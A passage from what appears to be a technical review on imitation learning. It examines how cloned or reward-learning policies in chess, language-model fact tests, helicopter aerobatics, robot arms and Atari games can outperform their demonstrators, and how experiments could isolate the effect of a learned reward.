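The effect depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a network's choices are. At temperature 1, the network picks each move with the probability it has learned. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling, which favours the most likely moves. Near 0, the network almost always picks the most likely move.

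Suppose three players supply equal numbers of games. In a certain position, each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. A policy cloned from all three gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. Sampled at temperature 1, it finds the best move as often as the players do. It finds it 57% of the time at temperature 0.5, 84% at 0.25, and almost always as the temperature approaches 0.

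Low temperature works here as a vote among the players, because it favours the move they choose most often as a group. A clone of any one player would get worse as the temperature fell, because each player's most common choice is a mistake. The vote would also fail if all three made the same mistake, since a clone of the group would give that mistake a probability of 60% and play it every time near temperature 0.

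Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone can't beat the best expert at temperature 1 if the experts all face the same mix of situations. If $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the experts' expected rewards, a perfect clone of the pooled data earns

$$\frac{R_1 + \cdots + R_k}{k} \;\le\; \max_i R_i.$$

At low temperature, the clone can exceed that limit if always choosing the most likely action performs better than the best expert. The simplest case is the grid demonstrator who wastes one action in ten, because there is only one expert and its mistakes are random.

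Three networks learned chess from games on the website Lichess between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Their training data contained only the moves and result of each game. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above the best players in their data, but the third did not surpass the best players in its own.

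For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, and in some of these it exceeded five percentage points. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

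Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data were less diverse. In common positions, the players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. But there are only three datasets, and stronger players also make fewer mistakes for a vote to remove, so the comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of skill. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

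### Combining what different people know

A vote doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well by relying on the people who know the subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection. It calls the chess effect skill denoising, and adds skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts that no one person knows all of.

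To study the three effects, they trained language models on facts about invented people and places. Simulated experts, each knowing only some of the facts, wrote the training texts. In the denoising test, each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

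Selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose two writers are each right 90% of the time about their own subject and 10% of the time about the other's, so each is right 50% of the time overall. If they write equally often about both subjects, a clone is also right 50% of the time. If 80% of the text on each subject comes from the writer who knows it, the clone's accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

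The clone beats both writers because they now write about different mixes of subjects, whereas the theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires the mix to be the same. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew.

Generalisation was harder. The test questions required two facts from different experts, such as a person's birthplace and the country that place is in. The model answered 34% of them correctly, while a simple guessing rule got 20%. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact first. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out that fact turns the problem into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

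None of these models learned a reward, yet all three effects can lift a policy above its best demonstrator by recombining what is already in the data. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their taxonomy, and that discovery might require a reward. The Q\*bert tactic that T-REX's policy found was a new skill in this sense, though T-REX's reward was a poor guide to the true score in that game.

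### Inferring the flight a pilot intended

Combining whole movements takes more care than voting on single moves. If two helicopters fly the same circle half a turn apart, their average position is always the circle's centre, so a controller that followed the average would hover. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) dealt with this problem in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, when they taught a remote-controlled helicopter to perform aerobatics.

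They assume that the pilot is trying to fly one ideal path, and that every demonstration is a flawed copy of it. A copy may run ahead or fall behind, drift slowly out of position, and contain random errors. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Match each moment of each demonstration to a moment on the current estimate of the ideal path.
2. Re-estimate the path so that it fits the matched demonstrations and roughly obeys the helicopter's dynamics.

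Coates and colleagues also gave the algorithm the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as to keep the helicopter in one place during flips and to fly a loop in a vertical plane. The matched demonstrations also showed how the helicopter responds at each stage of a manoeuvre, so Coates and colleagues used them to fit a separate model of the dynamics for each moment of the path.

The helicopter flew as well as the expert pilot and often better. It performed the first autonomous loops and a complete airshow. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) extended the method to chaos, often considered the most difficult manoeuvre in helicopter aerobatics, although the expert demonstrated only in-place flips.

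Unlike the chess networks, the helicopter's controller pursued an objective inferred from the demonstrations, which was to follow the estimated path. This work is therefore the closest of the three to inverse reinforcement learning. But the inferred path is only one possible cause of the improvement. The advice about staying in place removed drift that the pilot couldn't avoid, and the more accurate dynamics models would have helped the controller follow any path. To measure what the inference contributed, one could use the same controller and models to fly the pilot's best single demonstration.

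### A body that can do more than its operator showed

Sometimes the demonstrator makes no mistakes but is limited by the controls. With a gamepad, a person may be able to move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, while the robot can move along several at once. In the grid, a demonstrator who can't move diagonally needs at least 18 moves to cross from corner to corner, while an agent that could move diagonally would need only nine.

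*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* learns a reward for such cases that ignores the operator's actions. A network $f(s)$ estimates how close each state is to the goal. For a state $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration, the network is trained to output $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the progress made, $f(s')-f(s)$.

An earlier method used the same reward but trained $f$ towards zero in every state the robot reached during its own practice, so a shortcut through unrecorded states looked like a loss of progress. The newer method fills in the values between two states where the network's estimates are reliable. To judge reliability, it runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks that the estimates vary no more than they do for recorded states.

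Suppose $\delta = 0.95$. The robot leaves the recorded route 20 steps from the goal, where $f$ is 0.36, and rejoins it eight steps later at a state four steps from the goal, where $f$ is 0.81. Halfway along the shortcut, the method sets the target as if the robot were 12 steps from the goal, which gives 0.54. The shortcut now earns a reward for steady progress, so training encourages the policy to take it again.

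In a small grid world, the only demonstration followed two sides of the grid and took 32 steps. All the learned policies could also move diagonally. The method's policy averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24, while cloning, GAIL and the earlier progress reward all averaged more than 32. This is good evidence that the shorter paths came from how the method extends the reward to new states.

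The evidence from a maze is more mixed. The demonstrator steered a moving point with at most a tenth of the acceleration available to the learned policy. Demonstrations averaged 264 steps, compared with 113 for the earlier, simpler progress reward and about 101 for the new method, so the earlier reward accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gain. Stronger acceleration wasn't enough without a good reward. A version of GAIL that matches only states always used accelerations outside the demonstrator's range, but it reached the goal in 51% of runs.

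The progress reward alone doesn't explain why the policies were fast. Without discounting, it adds up to the same total along every complete route from the same start, as a shaping term does, so a slow route earns as much as a fast one. Discounting favours the fast route because it makes early progress worth more. The goal therefore comes from the demonstrations, but the preference for speed comes from the discount factor the researchers chose.

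The study tested an explicit preference for speed by adding a per-step penalty to the earlier progress reward. The policies took 111 to 119 steps, compared with 112 without the penalty. A policy trained on the penalty alone, with each run ending at the goal, would also be a useful comparison, because it would have the same body and the same incentive for speed but no learned reward.

The study also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, using demonstrations that people had given in simulation with a gamepad. The new policy took 12 seconds, while a clone of the demonstrators took 100. The clone moved much as the demonstrators did, but their own times may have differed.

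### Running a clone faster

A cloned policy may be enough to do the same task faster. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) executes a cloned policy faster than its demonstrations, with no learned reward and no practice.

Sending the same commands more quickly often fails, because the arm lags behind its targets and ends up in states missing from the clone's training data. SAIL therefore trains the clone to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations, instead of those the operator commanded, and uses a more precise controller to follow them. SAIL also slows the arm for delicate steps such as gripping an object, and keeps each new plan consistent with the last one unless the arm has strayed too far from it for it to be a useful guide.

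In five simulated tasks, SAIL's successful runs were 1.2 to 4.0 times as fast as the demonstrations, and its success rates were within five percentage points of a normal-speed clone's. On real robots, its successful runs were 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast across seven tasks. In six of the seven, SAIL also succeeded more often than a clone that was simply sped up. The exception was wiping a board, where SAIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the sped-up clone in nine.

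These speeds leave out failures. When folding cloth, for example, SAIL was 2.2 times as fast as the demonstrations but succeeded only three times in ten. Whether that surpasses the demonstrators depends on how much a failure matters. Engineers supplied the knowledge that faster is better, much as they supplied the signs of the features in Syed and Schapire's method.

### Practice and the search for novelty

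Practice can improve a policy even when the reward for it has little to do with the demonstrator's aim. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine three rewards:

- An imitation reward comes from a GAIL-style classifier.
- A curiosity reward is higher when a model trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state badly.
- A variety bonus is higher for states unlike the others in the agent's recent experience.

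Zhao and colleagues tested the combination, which they call ILDE, on six Atari games. The demonstrator was an agent trained on the true score, and the learner received only a tenth of the demonstrator's play from a single life. They also trained policies without some of the rewards, which shows unusually directly what each reward contributes. The table gives each policy's score divided by the demonstrator's average score, averaged over the six games.

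| Rewards used in practice | Score relative to demonstrator | Games above demonstrator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 0.37 | 1 |
| Imitation and variety | 0.64 | 2 |
| Curiosity | 4.87 | 5 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 |
| Curiosity and variety | 4.71 | 5 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 |

Without the imitation reward, the policies still averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score, about 86% of the full method's improvement. The demonstrations contributed to that result because the curiosity model learned from them. But the curiosity reward favours departing from what the demonstrator did, so it is not an estimate of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

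Even the remaining 14% is uncertain. Adding the imitation reward raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33 when the variety bonus was present, but lowered it from 4.87 to 3.50 when it wasn't. Most of both changes came from Q\*bert, where scores varied enormously between training runs. The average Q\*bert score was 70,566 with all three rewards and 54,169 without the imitation reward, but with ten runs of each, that difference is only about half its standard error.

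Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method beats the demonstrator partly because seeking novelty suits these games. A player who survives and makes progress sees new screens, so curiosity and the score often reward the same behaviour. On simulated robots, the full method had a smaller advantage over using the curiosity reward alone. For one walking robot, the two methods averaged 998 and 997. A task that requires a robot to hold still would be a much harder test.

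### Fine-tuning large robot policies

Engineers now often start from a large pretrained policy and improve it through practice. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does this with pi-0.5, a model that controls robots using camera images. The researchers first fine-tune pi-0.5 on demonstrations by cloning, then freeze it and train a much smaller network alongside it. The robot carries out the average of the two networks' actions.

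The learned reward comes from a clone too. Before practice begins, the small network learns to imitate the demonstrations. If $\pi$ is its policy at that point and $p$ is a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\,\bigl[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log p(a\mid s)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose there are four actions and $\alpha = 1$. In a recorded state, the clone might give the recorded action a probability of 0.9, for a reward of 1.28, and each other action 0.033, for a reward of −2.01. Scherer and colleagues use a network that returns to uniform probabilities in unfamiliar states, so every action there has a reward of 0.

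Success ends the run, so positive rewards could encourage the robot to delay. Scherer and colleagues therefore shift the rewards so that none are positive. In the example, the three values become 0, −3.30 and −1.28, so the robot loses reward by leaving familiar states as well as by acting unlike the demonstrators. This is close to the grid reward that marks only the recorded actions.

Scherer and colleagues compared the learned reward with ordinary task feedback, which in five of their six simulated tasks was −1 for each step until the robot succeeded. One comparison method used the same small network, initial cloning and starting data as their own method. Another, an existing method called ResFit, trains corrections to a frozen policy. The table gives median success rates at the end of training.

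| Task | Clone (pi-0.5) | Learned reward | Task feedback, similar setup | ResFit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 5% | 100% |
| Mug clean-up | 68% | 80% | 10% | 94% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer clean-up | 98% | 100% | 12% | 98% |

The learned reward did far better than task feedback in the similar setup, but Scherer and colleagues' method also penalises the policy for moving away from the clone, unlike the comparison method. That penalty could explain why their policy kept its initial skill while the other lost it. Without a learned reward, ResFit did as well or better on coffee and mug clean-up, and nearly as well on hammer clean-up. The strongest evidence for the learned reward comes from threading, where the robot has to align an object precisely before inserting it. Even there, ResFit's results varied widely between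 training runs, and some runs reached a high success rate.

Practice also beat additional demonstrations in a real task, pushing a cube along a track. The robot succeeded almost every time after about 28 minutes of practice, whereas a clone trained on a similar amount of extra demonstration data succeeded about half the time. More demonstrations worked better for nut assembly, where ten times as many raised the clone's success rate to 54%.

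All of these comparisons are with a clone or another training method, so they don't show that the robot surpassed its demonstrators. The reward gives little reason to expect it would. Scherer and colleagues warn that their method reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. Practice instead corrects the clone's tendency to drift into states from which it can't complete the task.

### Isolating the reward's contribution

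To find out what a learned reward adds, researchers should compare policies that differ only in their reward, including one that practises without the learned reward. All the policies should start from the same clone, get equal practice, and have the same body, exploration bonuses, temperature and penalty for moving away from the clone. Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, and its results also show why researchers should repeat the comparison with and without each of the other bonuses.

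Researchers should train another policy on a constant reward, as in the tests of D-REX. A constant equal to the learned reward's average over the demonstrations would give the policy a similar incentive to prolong or shorten a run. Any remaining advantage for the learned reward would then come from how it distinguishes between states and actions. Researchers could also make every run the same length, so that all runs earn the same total under the constant reward.

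A shuffled reward tests whether the information in the demonstrations matters or whether any reward of the same form would do. For T-REX, researchers would shuffle the ranking and then fit the reward as usual. For the progress reward, they would shuffle the order of the states within each demonstration. Both shuffled rewards would use the same kind of network and the same recordings as the original, but would have no systematic connection with the task.

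A single shuffle could mislead, because some random rankings are fairly accurate by luck. With 12 recordings, about one random ranking in eight puts at least 63% of the pairs in the right order. The online workers' ranking for Beam Rider also got 63% right, and T-REX used it to score more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Researchers should therefore use several shuffles, or choose rankings that put exactly half of the 66 pairs in the right order.

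The constant or shuffled reward may also take the policy past its demonstrators, as wrong rewards sometimes did in offline training. The advantage of the learned reward may then be that the policy needs less practice, not that it reaches a higher final score. In the maze, for example, a policy that loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal might eventually match the 101 steps taken by the policy trained on the progress reward, but only after wandering for a long time before its first success. Researchers should therefore compare the policies throughout training and measure how much practice each needs to overtake the best demonstration.
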